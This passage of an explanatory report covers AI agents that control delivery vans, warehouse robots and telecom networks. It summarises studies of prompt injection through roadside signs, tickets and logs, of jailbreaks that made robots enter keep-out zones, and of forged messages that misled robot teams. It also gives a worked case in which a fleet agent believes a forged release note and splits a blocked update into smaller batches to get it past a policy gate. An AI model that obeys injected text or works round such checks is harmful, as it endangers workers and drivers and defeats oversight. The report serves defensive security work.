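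*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar rates for navigation. In a simulated city, printed text succeeded in 98% of trials against six of ten models, and in 31% against the most resistant one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In physical tests, six models had rates of 80% to 98%. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen word, whether or not a vehicle would have crashed. But when the object carrying the text filled only 3% of the image, none of the six models tested in the city followed the text in more than 8% of trials.

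All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models resist injected text much better in office and coding tasks, but those tests do not measure how they respond to roadside signs. Removing text from the images would not stop every attack. *PhysPatch* (2025) used image patches instead of written instructions to make GPT-4o report a speed-limit sign, and succeeded on 35% of 100 driving images.

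More recent evidence comes from tests of Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write out their reasoning as well as predicting a path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) left the camera images unchanged but added errors to the text command, such as misspellings and odd capitals, that didn't alter its meaning. In a simulator where each decision affected the model's next input, up to 72% of runs deviated substantially further from the correct path than they did with clean text. The errors were random at every step, so ordinary transcription errors might have some of the same effect. Simple text filtering removed much of the problem.

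The model's stated reasoning was a poor predictor of its driving. Sometimes the reasoning changed but the path did not, and sometimes the vehicle went far off course while the reasoning barely changed. A monitor that reads the model's explanation could therefore miss a dangerous manoeuvre. A Simplex monitor that measures free distance with a laser scanner does not depend on signs, commands or explanations, but it will not detect that a false sign has sent the van down the wrong street.

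### Signed messages can still be false

Vehicles can also warn each other by radio. In vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and direction, typically up to ten times a second. These messages can reveal a car braking around a corner, where the cameras of other vehicles may not detect it. Roadside equipment can add warnings about traffic lights, accidents or closed lanes.

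The IEEE 1609.2 standard defines how to secure such messages. The sender attaches a digital signature and a certificate from an authority that the receiver trusts. The receiver checks that nobody has altered the message, that the certificate is valid at the current time and place, and that it permits the sender to issue this type of message. For example, an ordinary van cannot pose as an ambulance unless it holds an ambulance's certificate.

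None of these checks establishes that the message is true. An attacker who takes over a van's radio unit can make it sign a report of an imaginary traffic jam with a genuine certificate. If the attacker instead feeds false signals to the van's satellite receiver, the radio unit will sign a false position even though it has not been compromised itself. The authorities can revoke a certificate, but only after someone has noticed the false messages.

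Misbehaviour detection tries to identify false messages. A plausibility check tests whether what a message reports is physically possible. For example, a van cannot travel at 150 m/s or drive through a building. A consistency check compares the message with other information, such as the sender's last message, the receiver's own sensors or reports from other vehicles. A van moving at 20 m/s should advance about 2 m between messages sent a tenth of a second apart, so a jump of 50 m is suspicious.

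The checks need some tolerance because even genuine position reports contain errors. Suppose 50 vehicles are in range and each sends ten messages a second. A check that wrongly flags one genuine message in 10,000 would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. If engineers loosen the check to allow 0.5 m of error between messages, a reported position that drifts by 0.3 m per message will pass and be 30 m wrong after ten seconds. Comparing positions over longer periods would catch this drift, but a false vehicle that moves realistically from the start can pass that check too.

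Comparing reports from several vehicles can be unreliable because the receiver may not know how many vehicles sent them. To protect drivers from tracking, vehicles use short-lived certificates that do not reveal their identity, and they change them regularly. A compromised vehicle that holds several valid certificates at once can pose as several vehicles that all confirm the same traffic jam.

The delivery company should therefore use V2X messages to inform decisions, but a message alone should never authorize an action. The fleet agent might suggest a slightly longer route in response to an unconfirmed report of a jam, but a gate should require a road authority's record or the company's own measurements before the agent diverts 100 vans. A van can safely slow down for an unconfirmed warning, though an attacker could exploit that to cause delays. It should not speed up or enter a junction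 just because it receives a message that the way is clear.

### What the regulations and standards ask for

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle, including risks from suppliers and company servers, and to keep watching for attacks after selling the vehicles. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the engineering work in more detail. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes of attack, and rate how serious and feasible each attack is.

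An AI agent makes attack feasibility hard to rate. Any document the agent reads could carry an attack, and an attacker may need no equipment, only a sentence in a release note. The rating can also become outdated as attackers get stronger models, even if the vehicle does not change.

UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to know which software each vehicle has, check that an update is compatible, protect it from tampering, and determine whether it affects anything the authorities approved. For over-the-air updates, the vehicle needs enough power to finish and must return to the previous version or a safe state if the update fails. If installing the update while driving could be dangerous, the vehicle must prevent it.

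These rules concern software in the vehicle. If an assistant's model runs on a server, its provider could replace the model without the vehicle installing an update. The carmaker would need to record the model, prompt and tool versions as carefully as it records the vehicle's software versions.

Both regulations have applied to all new cars and vans in the European Union since July 2024. They bind the carmaker, but not a delivery company that later connects its own agent to the vans. The United States is not part of the agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals under these regulations, so a company there would have to put similar duties into its contracts.

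ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the vehicle. The rating, from A to D, determines how strict the development process must be. The approach assumes that engineers can state what a component should do and trace each requirement to a test. A language model has no such specification for every input. Engineers can instead assign the safety requirement to a simple monitor and its fallback, provided a failure of the model cannot disable them.

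ISO 21448 instead covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Al-Refai and colleagues attribute these hazards to functional insufficiencies and gaps in the specification. For example, a planner might mistake an advertisement for a road sign. The standard leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity engineering, so if someone prints text to mislead the planner, the same error falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The teams working on each standard could each assume that the other has dealt with the error, so a carmaker that uses a language model as a planner should analyse the accidental and deliberate versions together.

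ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, adapts the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and test data, an argument that the evidence is sufficient, and monitoring after release. These are harder to apply to an agent because much of its behaviour depends on material outside the training data, including the prompt, the tools and whatever the agent reads during use. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model may also know little about how the developer trained it.

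The UN has also drafted a regulation on automated driving systems in general. The earlier UN Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping. The new draft would require a carmaker to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and to report on how the system performs in use. The UN forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. Countries have six months to object after they receive notice of an adopted regulation, so even if the vote happens on schedule, the regulation would not take effect before about January 2027. Carmakers can use the draft to prepare, but they cannot get approval under it in 2026.

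### An unsafe update request, from start to refusal

Suppose the delivery company has 400 vans and an attacker has taken over a supplier's account. The attacker publishes a harmful update for the braking software, with the supplier's valid signature. In the release note, the attacker describes a dangerous fault, asks for immediate installation on every van, and claims the carmaker has already approved the update.

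The fleet agent reads the note and believes it. It proposes `install_update(package, vans, start)`, with all 400 vans and an immediate start. This is still only a candidate output. The policy gate then makes four checks:

| Check | Where the gate looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the package? | Supplier's signature | Pass |
| Has the carmaker released this exact package for these vans? | Carmaker's release register | Fail |
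| Is every van parked, with enough battery power? | Status reports from the vans | Fail: 130 are moving |
| Is the first batch small enough? | Company limit of four vans | Fail |

The gate refuses the request and records the missing release as the main reason. The approval claimed in the note has no effect because the gate reads approvals only from the carmaker's register, which neither the agent nor the supplier can write to.

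The agent may then try to help by splitting the job into 100 batches of four parked vans, which would satisfy the last two checks. The gate still refuses every batch because the carmaker has not released the package. After the second refusal, the gate suspends the agent's permission to request updates and alerts a member of staff, who calls the carmaker on a number not taken from the release note.

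Each van also enforces its own rules. If a faulty gate sent the command anyway, any van in motion would refuse to install the package. Parked vans could still accept it if they checked only the supplier's signature, so they should require the carmaker's signature as well.

If the attacker has also compromised the carmaker's release process, the package passes the first two checks, and the batch limit becomes the main protection. Four parked vans install the update, and the company tests their brakes before updating any more. If the fault appears in that test, at most four vans are affected, but an update designed to fail a week later would pass. The limit also delays genuine repairs. If the company updates 4 vans on the first day, 40 on the second and 356 on the third, most of the fleet waits two days for a real braking fix, and the company must decide whether those vans may be driven in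 the meantime.

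## What do robots require?

A warehouse robot starts a new action every few seconds, often near people. Some of the checks that protect the delivery vans, such as holding back an update for two days, are too slow for it. Others depend on facts about the room that the language model may have wrong.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a worker tells a robot to fetch a crate from shelf 12. A language model breaks the request into steps, and ordinary software turns each step into a call to a skill, a ready-made program for one kind of movement. A conventional controller works out the wheel speeds and joint angles many times a second. Sensors then report what happened, and the model uses that report to plan its next step. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, survey attacks on systems of this kind. Harmful candidates can arise at every stage:

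| Stage | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Fetch the crate from shelf 12" | Someone forges a request or plays a recording |
| Scene description | A map of shelves, robots and people | The map omits a person or contains a false position |
| Plan | Drive to the shelf, lift the crate, return | Planted text or a backdoor adds a step |
| Skill call | `navigate(aisle_4)` | The model names the wrong aisle or invents a skill |
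| Low-level control | Wheel speeds and joint angles | An attacker changes a speed limit |
| Feedback | "Crate secured" | A false report of success triggers the next step |

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which produces movements directly from camera images and an instruction. A policy gate then has no skill calls to check, so the operator has to limit the robot's speed, force and position instead.

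A command that sounds harmless can also be dangerous in some settings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* points out that moving forward is safe in an open space but dangerous beside a cliff or a person. Setting a box down is routine at a packing station, but in front of a fire exit it blocks the way out. A filter that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart. The survey also describes models that refused a command in words but still produced the code to carry it out, so a test has to record what the robot does as well as what the model writes.

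### Attacks on single robots

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) tested whether jailbreaks developed for chatbots could also make robots move dangerously. One target was the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that took spoken commands through GPT-3.5. It generally refused direct requests to enter a keep-out zone, but simple jailbreak templates often made it comply. RoboPAIR, an automated method that searches for prompts that yield executable commands, often had a 100% success rate on the Go2, a wheeled Jackal robot and a driving model.

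GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models' progress in office and coding tests is only indirect evidence about the models robots use now. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Unitree staff, the Go2-Air robots currently sold in China run on Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025.

Researchers have also studied attacks other than spoken commands. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that records where each attack was tested, lists a study that used misleading printed text against real robots. It also lists a backdoor that persists when a developer trains the model further, tested both in simulation and on a real robot. Its entries on attacks that spread from one robot to others include two from 2026, both tested only in simulation.

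Some attackers can take control of a robot without misleading a language model. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots. It could give someone nearby full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a breach in February 2026 that exposed about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums to remote control. A hijacked robot still has its genuine identity, so other robots may accept its reports.

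### How one robot can mislead a team

Huang, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of such reports on robot teams in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. They tested attacks by an outsider who could only talk to one robot, and by an insider who controlled one robot and could send messages in its name. The attacker supplied a false claim in the form the team normally used, such as a progress report or an approval, instead of ordering the other robots to misbehave. A robot that would refuse a suspicious instruction may act on the same content when a teammate reports it as a fact.

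The violations included leaving an assigned zone, using a camera where privacy rules forbade it and approving an invalid handover of goods. Across all tasks and models, the outsider caused 47% of the possible violations and the insider 54%. Without the safety rules in the robots' instructions, the figures rose to 62% and 79%. These rates exclude the insider's own robot.

In one task, six robot dogs patrolled a warehouse and sent messages directly to one another. The table shows the average number of violations, out of six for the outsider and five for the insider.

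| Model | Outsider, with safety rules | Outsider, without | Insider, with safety rules | Insider, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Safety rules in the prompt helped GPT-4o considerably but barely helped the other two models. All three date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to a robot that uses a newer model.

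The way robots communicate also affects how many violations an outsider or insider can cause. One test compared two arrangements for a patrol of six robot dogs and three drones. In the first, a central planner proposed a plan and the robots then discussed it among themselves. In the second, the robots reported only to the planner, which revised the plan. With Qwen3, the outsider caused 8.8 of nine possible violations in the first arrangement and 0.6 in the second. The insider caused 3.6 of eight in the first and 0.8 in the second.

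Huang, Liu and colleagues also rank fully decentralised teams as the most vulnerable, but this ranking is less certain because they tested those teams on different tasks from the other two arrangements. A central planner does not always stop the insider, who still caused 4.6 of eight violations through it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. False claims generally did less harm in a task where robots had to inspect goods before handing them over, probably because the robots could compare the claims with their own evidence.

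The team then added software that checked whether a local inspection or a verified plan supported each message, and attached a warning to any claim that had neither. In tests with Qwen3, this check reduced the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. For the warehouse patrol with one compromised robot, the rate fell from 100% to 55.6%.

The remaining violations are unsurprising because the check only labelled messages and left the decision to the language model. A warehouse operator could have the policy gate block any entry that depends on an unverified claim. Each test set-up had only three runs, and the team has not yet tested the attacks or the check on larger groups of real robots.

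### Turning general rules into constraints for one room

A rule such as "do not endanger people" is too general for ordinary software to enforce. RoboGuard, the two-part system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), translates such rules into constraints for the robot's current surroundings.

The first is a separate language model, called the root-of-trust model, which receives the safety rules and a description of the scene but not the user's request. A jailbreak in the request therefore cannot reach it. It writes the constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. If the scene description places a worker in aisle 4, one constraint might be

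G ¬enter(aisle 4)

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". A rule about order could be

¬lift(crate) U inspect(crate)

where U means "until". The robot must not lift the crate before inspecting it, and it must inspect it eventually.

The second part is ordinary software that compares the planner's proposal with these constraints. If the two conflict, it finds the sequence of actions closest to the original plan that satisfies the constraints. For example, if the planner proposes reaching shelf 12 through aisle 4, the software could send the robot through aisle 5 instead. If no safe route exists, the robot has to wait.

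*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5% in tests that included a real robot. At a rate of 2.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of getting one unsafe plan through in about 27 independent attempts. The result also depends on the scene description. If the map omits a worker in aisle 4, the root-of-trust model has no basis for writing a constraint for that aisle.

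Asking another general-purpose model to check each action may not help. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) found that an off-the-shelf model brought no improvement when it chose among candidate actions in simulated household tasks without an attacker. A model trained on examples of failure raised task success from 65% to 71% on one benchmark and from 44% to 49% on another. These figures don't measure how often the agent acted safely.

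### Supervising the robot while it moves

RoboGuard checks a plan before the robot starts, but a worker may enter the aisle a few seconds later. Qin and colleagues therefore combine checks before an action with supervision during it. Each skill comes with a description of what must be true before it runs, which permissions it needs, how risky it is and how to reverse it. For a grasping skill, the object must be visible and the arm ready, and the robot reverses the action by releasing the object and pulling back.

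The planner can move the robot only by requesting a skill. One check determines whether the robot may use that skill in the current environment. A second check can allow the request, change it, refuse it or refer it to a person. It might allow a grasp near people, for example, but reduce the force and speed. A monitor then tracks the robot's movement and can pause it, and a recovery component determines whether the robot should retry, retreat or call for help.

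Qin and colleagues tested this design only in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base. They compared it with direct execution and with a filter modelled on RoboGuard.

| Result | Direct execution | Filter before execution | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during execution | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe actions that continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
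| Successful recoveries from failure | 33.4% | 38.3% | 90.7% |

The filter detected no violations during execution because it had no monitor. It was also a simplified stand-in, so the comparison is weak evidence about RoboGuard itself. The 61.3% follows largely from the researchers' decision to set the monitor's chance of detecting a violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment, for an average of 60%. A real monitor's detection rate would depend on its sensors.

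The monitor detected people coming too close in only 24.8% of cases. The simulation turned this check on only in the environment marked as shared with people, so most of the misses came from settings where it was off. If someone marks a warehouse aisle as free of people by mistake, or an attacker changes the label, the robot loses this protection where people may be present. The operator should keep the check on everywhere and prevent the agent from changing the label.

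The system rejected none of the 493 authorised requests in one set of results. However, the simulation clearly separated permitted from forbidden actions, and Qin and colleagues expect false rejections in real use. Attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time. The software can cancel a command it has not yet sent, but it cannot stop a crate from falling once the robot has dropped it.

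### Authenticated messages

Any such check is weaker if anyone on the network can pose as a robot. Zhan and colleagues tested this with three language-model agents that controlled real lights, switches and other household devices. The agents exchanged messages through a central program called a broker, using MQTT, a protocol common in connected devices.

All 100 commands from cooperative agents carried complete records of who had sent them and why. But the broker accepted a command with no sender, a command with a false sender, a repeated old command and one sent directly to a safety-critical channel. The sender's name was just text in the message, and the set-up could not verify it. A command produced a confirmed action in about 117 milliseconds, too quickly for a person to intervene.

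Zhan and colleagues name three remedies, which they did not test:

- Each agent signs its messages with its own key, and the broker verifies the signature.
- Each message carries a number that the sender uses only once, so the broker can reject a repeat.
- The broker limits each agent to the channels it needs.

These measures would stop an outsider from impersonating a robot, but a compromised robot could still sign a false report, just as a compromised vehicle can sign a false message.

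Forged messages can also disrupt a team without triggering a harmful action. After the researchers sent several, one agent began to treat the whole channel as hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator. They had to restore its trust through a separate messaging service. An emergency stop should therefore never depend on whether a language model accepts a message as genuine.

A lost connection creates a similar problem. When the team switched off a mobile agent's Wi-Fi, the agent took 35.7 seconds to reconnect through a backup link. That link was an unusual one for developers, so a normal switch would probably be faster. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel about 54 m in 35.7 seconds, so it must be able to stop without the network.

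### What the standards and the law require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools, surroundings and work near people. The new edition gives more detailed requirements for safety functions and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. ISO 10218 mainly covers robot arms, while ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks and many warehouse vehicles.

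ISO 10218-2 includes a method for calculating how far a moving robot must stay from a person. Leaving out the margins for measurement error, the distance is

*S* = 1.6(*t* + *v*/*b*) + *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

The last two terms give the stopping distance, as for the delivery van, with speed *v*, braking delay *t* and deceleration *b*. The first term adds how far a person walking at 1.6 m/s could move before the robot stops. For a robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and has a braking delay of 0.2 seconds, *S* is about 3.0 m. If the robot first had to wait two seconds for a language model, it would need 9.2 m, more than the width of many work areas. The stop function therefore has to run on separate safety equipment.

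For a wheeled robot on a level floor, cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually a safe fallback. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone or drop what it carries. It may need to put down its load and kneel before the power goes off. This fallback depends on working motors, sensors and balance software, so it is much harder to verify than a brake. ISO has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively control their balance, including legged ones. Until the standard is available, an operator can keep people outside the area a two-legged robot could reach if it fell.

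IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. An operator divides the system into zones whose parts have similar security needs, and controls every connection between zones. The standards define four levels of protection, the lowest against accidental misuse and the highest against a skilled attacker with extensive resources. In the warehouse, the language model and the material it reads could form one zone, and the robots' brakes and safety scanners another. The policy gate would control the connection between them.

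In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. The regulation originally gave 14 January 2027 as its date of application, and a correction changed this to 20 January 2027. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed further amendments, mainly on digital documentation and technical specifications, so manufacturers should check the latest consolidated text. The regulation as adopted includes these requirements:

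- A connection to another device must not create a hazardous situation, and the manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour or some autonomy must not go beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must support a log of interventions and safety-software versions, kept for five years after each upload.

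An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep language models out of the emergency stop. The rules may also affect companies that only use robots. If the warehouse company connects its own agent to robots it already owns, it could take on the manufacturer's duties. This would happen if the manufacturer had not planned for the change and the change created a hazard that required new protective measures.

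### One false message in the warehouse

Suppose an attacker has taken over robot 7 through a flaw in its wireless connection. A worker is restocking a shelf in aisle 4, but robot 7 reports that the aisle is empty. The warehouse agent then proposes `send_robot(robot_3, aisle_4, 1.5)`, which would send robot 3 to the aisle at 1.5 metres per second.

The message broker accepts the report because the signature is genuine, the message is new and robot 7 is allowed to report what it observes. The policy gate, however, treats a robot's observation as a claim, not permission to enter, and checks the sign-in panel and a fixed sensor at the end of the aisle. Both show that the worker is still there, so the gate refuses the request and reroutes robot 3.

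This decision would not change even if all the other robots repeated robot 7's claim, because the gate does not count how many robots agree. The gate also stops using robot 7's reports and alerts a technician to inspect the robot. Robot 7 may still be moving under the attacker's control, so its scanner and brakes must work independently of the compromised computer, and staff need a way to cut its drive power directly.

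If the worker forgot to sign in and the fixed sensor failed, the gate might let robot 3 enter. The robot's own safety scanner would then have to stop it. With a clear view of at least 3.0 m, the scanner could stop the robot in time from 1.5 m/s. If stacked boxes limit the view to 1 m, the same formula allows only about 0.5 m/s, before any margin for error. The gate should base that lower speed on the aisle's fixed layout and not on reports that the boxes have gone, because those might also come from robot 7.

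The attacker could instead have robot 7 report people in every aisle. The other robots could safely stay out, but orders would stop. Fixed sensors would let the gate reopen some aisles, and staff would have to inspect any aisles the sensors do not fully cover.

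## What do telecommunications networks require?

A single wrong setting in a telecommunications network can cut off millions of people at once, including the engineers who would have to correct it. An operator usually has minutes or hours to check a change, so its checks can be slower than a robot's. The operator's main concerns are how far a change can spread and whether anyone can still reverse it.

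### From an intent to a changed setting

An intent states what the network should achieve, but not which settings would achieve it. Suppose an engineer at the mobile operator writes, "Keep video uploads smooth around the stadium until midnight without affecting emergency calls." The agent has to work out which cells cover the stadium, how much capacity the uploads need and which settings to change. Ordinary software then sends the changes to the equipment.

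That equipment belongs to three parts of the network. The radio network connects phones to antennas, the transport network carries traffic between sites, and the core identifies subscribers and connects their calls and data. The stadium request might need changes in all three.

Open radio networks, which let an operator combine equipment and software from different companies, have two controllers that divide the work by speed (Gajjar and Shah, 2026, *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*). The slower controller runs programs called rApps, which make decisions that take more than a second, such as setting an energy-saving policy. The faster one runs xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to one second and might move traffic from a crowded cell to its neighbour.

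Gajjar and Shah propose using a language model in the slower controller to turn intents into policies. Smaller language models in the faster controller would set goals and limits for existing specialised programs, which would still schedule radio transmissions every few milliseconds. The language models would stay out of the fastest loop, but they could change the limits on the programs that run in it. Operators should keep any limit they rely on for safety beyond the models' control.

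*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) cites an early benchmark for translating requirements into settings. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, was almost always right on simple requirements but did worse on complex ones. Later tests involve several steps. *NetConfArena* (2026) gives agents up to 20 turns to configure a network, and *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) scores whether an agent recognises the intent, calls the right tools and resolves the problem.

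### What Level 4 autonomy means

TM Forum, an industry association, rates network autonomy on six levels. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes the two ends of the scale as fully manual (Level 0) and fully autonomous (Level 5). Level 4 is where a network begins to make decisions itself instead of following automation that people have defined, according to TM Forum's *Where are operators on the path to truly autonomous networks?*

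A Level 4 autonomy rating applies to a particular job, not to a whole network. TM Forum defines Level 4 as covering "select scenarios" and Level 5 as covering all scenarios (Telecoms Tech News, *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, 2026). An operator could announce Level 4 for detecting faulty cells while its engineers still change the core network by hand.

This distinction helps explain why the published figures differ so much. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports that 6% of operators run highly autonomous networks and projects that 22% will reach Level 4 within three years. Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks*, written before the end of 2025, reports that 20% of surveyed operators had reached Level 4 or 5 in some domains. TM Forum's March 2026 report, *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks*, finds many operators declaring and validating Level 4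 in select domains. Huawei says that its Level 4 products for single scenarios were running in more than 130 commercial networks by the end of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei unveils AI Centric Network roadmap, U6 GHz products, 5G Advanced strategy* (2026). The company next aims to automate a whole domain, such as transport.

None of these figures is a count of language-model agents, since an operator can automate a narrow job with rules or conventional machine learning. *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026) finds that most operators are still piloting agentic AI. There is little public evidence that any operator lets a language model change a live core network without supervision.

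### How well agents find faults

An agent has to find out what is wrong with a network before it can repair it. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 234 tasks built from real maintenance cases, with recorded outputs from several manufacturers' equipment. In 126 tasks, the agent has to name every fault, its location and cause. In the other 108, it has to reconstruct the route that traffic takes through the network.

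| Agent software and model | Faults correctly diagnosed | Routes correctly reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 48% | 88% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 32% |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen3.7-Max | 25% | 41% |
| Hermes Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17% | 27% |
| Human experts | 81% | 96% |

The experts took 40 to 60 minutes per task. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, one of the companies whose equipment appears in the tasks.

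Some of the agents' worst results came from faults that sound simple. No agent correctly diagnosed more than about 11% of the 28 tasks in which one or more network interfaces had been switched off. These tasks had an average of about two disabled interfaces each, and an answer counted only if it included every fault. An agent that repairs only one of several faults before closing the ticket may leave customers without service.

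GPT-5.5 diagnosed 60 tasks correctly, but in 47 of them it skipped at least one check that experts considered necessary. The scoring was strict, giving credit only for the exact command on the right device. Even so, a policy gate should require the results of these checks before allowing a repair, because a correct guess and a wrong one can look the same at that point.

Some agents also struggled when the most direct evidence was missing. On 19 tasks, GPT-5.5 found the cause 14 times when it could run the decisive command, but 7 times when it had to infer the cause from the output of other commands. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it 14 times in both cases. An attacker who disabled a diagnostic command might therefore make some agents much less accurate without planting false information.

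In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the agents worked with recorded outputs and could not change any equipment, so an agent's score does not show whether it would have fixed the fault or made the outage worse.

### Where attackers can reach the agent

A network agent reads customers' complaints, suppliers' manuals, contractors' notes on tickets, and logs that may contain text a customer chose, such as the name of a home router.

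*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents respond to malicious instructions placed in tickets, alerts, logs, repair instructions and chat messages. Half of its 80 attack scenarios openly tell the agent to ignore its rules, while the others use a plausible pretext, such as a false approval or an urgent message from a supplier. Three small models were tested on each scenario, and a model failed a test if it changed the configuration without approval or requested sensitive information.

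| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 25.6% |
| Safety rules, repeated after the outside text | 21.7% |
| Marking the outside text as untrusted | 18.3% |
| Second call to the same model, as a judge | 10.0% |
| Blocking every configuration change | 5.0% |
| Policy gate that checks the approval record | 0% |

The remaining 5% in the second-to-last row were probably requests for the network's internal layout, which the block on configuration changes did not cover. In a separate test, that block also stopped all 30 approved changes, which made the agent useless for repairs. The policy gate allowed all 30 after checking the tool, device and exact change against the operator's approval record and confirming that the maintenance window was open.

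The models all date from 2024 or earlier and the attacks did not adapt, so these rates may not hold for newer models or for attackers who do adapt. For the judge, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from zero with Llama 3.1 to 29% with Qwen2.5.

The gate's perfect score follows from its design, since none of the attacks had a genuine approval. Shayoni and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot edit the approval record. Their test also ended after one action. When the gate blocked a change, it usually fetched logs instead, and in a longer workflow those logs could contain more of the attacker's text.

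*A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that attackers could also use malicious prompts to make a model reveal configuration data, network layouts or customer records. Least privilege limits how much such a prompt could extract.

Open radio networks add another route for attack, because rApps and xApps can come from outside companies. A compromised app could report false measurements or put instructions in a text field that the agent reads. The app's messages would still carry valid credentials, as would those from a compromised vehicle or robot.

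A shared context protocol, which gives agents a common way to exchange data and use tools, could then spread the attack. Gajjar and Shah tested TeleMCP, one such protocol, on network log analysis. Putting all the logs in the prompt overloaded the model and made every answer wrong. A general-purpose protocol gave accurate results but used more than 1.6 million tokens. TeleMCP used about 81% fewer because it selected and structured the data first.

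The same protocol connects radio, transport and core, and Gajjar and Shah argue that one injection could spread across all three. They did not measure how often this would happen. An operator can limit the risk by keeping provenance labels on shared data and giving each part of the network its own policy gate.

### Standards for network agents are unfinished

3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards, is still studying what 6G should do. It approved TR 22.870, its report on 6G uses and requirements, in March 2026, and AI was among the most heated topics, according to 3GPP (2026). *AI Agent Use Cases and Requirements in 6G Network* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on that report for examples of agents in future networks. In June, 3GPP announced that its members had agreed a timeline for Release 21, which will contain the first 6G specifications (*First 6G RAN study approved*,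 2026).

The security work is at an earlier stage. The February 2026 version of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) is an unapproved draft, and its cover carries a warning not to implement it.

Engineers are also discussing how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. Shuang and Menghan (2026) track this work in *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is not a standard and expires in January 2027. Slides for an IETF meeting describe how a phone's agent, the operator and outside services might register, find and authorise one another. Two possible architectures are still under discussion.

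The O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for open radio networks, has four main security documents covering requirements, protocols, tests and threats. The European standards body ETSI and its North American counterpart ATIS both published them in 2025 (O-RAN Alliance, 2026). These rules help control which components can connect and what they can access, but an injected instruction can still travel through a connection that follows all of them.

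ETSI's own AI security specification, TS 104 223, published in April 2025, sets baseline requirements for AI systems in any sector. An operator that wants to use agents on today's networks therefore has to write most of its telecom-specific rules itself. Al-Refai and colleagues found that research on communication networks has the same gaps as research on vehicles and power systems, including few safety guarantees under attack and little formal verification or monitoring during operation.

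### How one change stopped a national network

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, home internet and telephone services nationwide, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Many could not reach emergency services or make electronic payments. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) traces the outage, which involved no AI agent or attacker, to a configuration change by Rogers' own staff.

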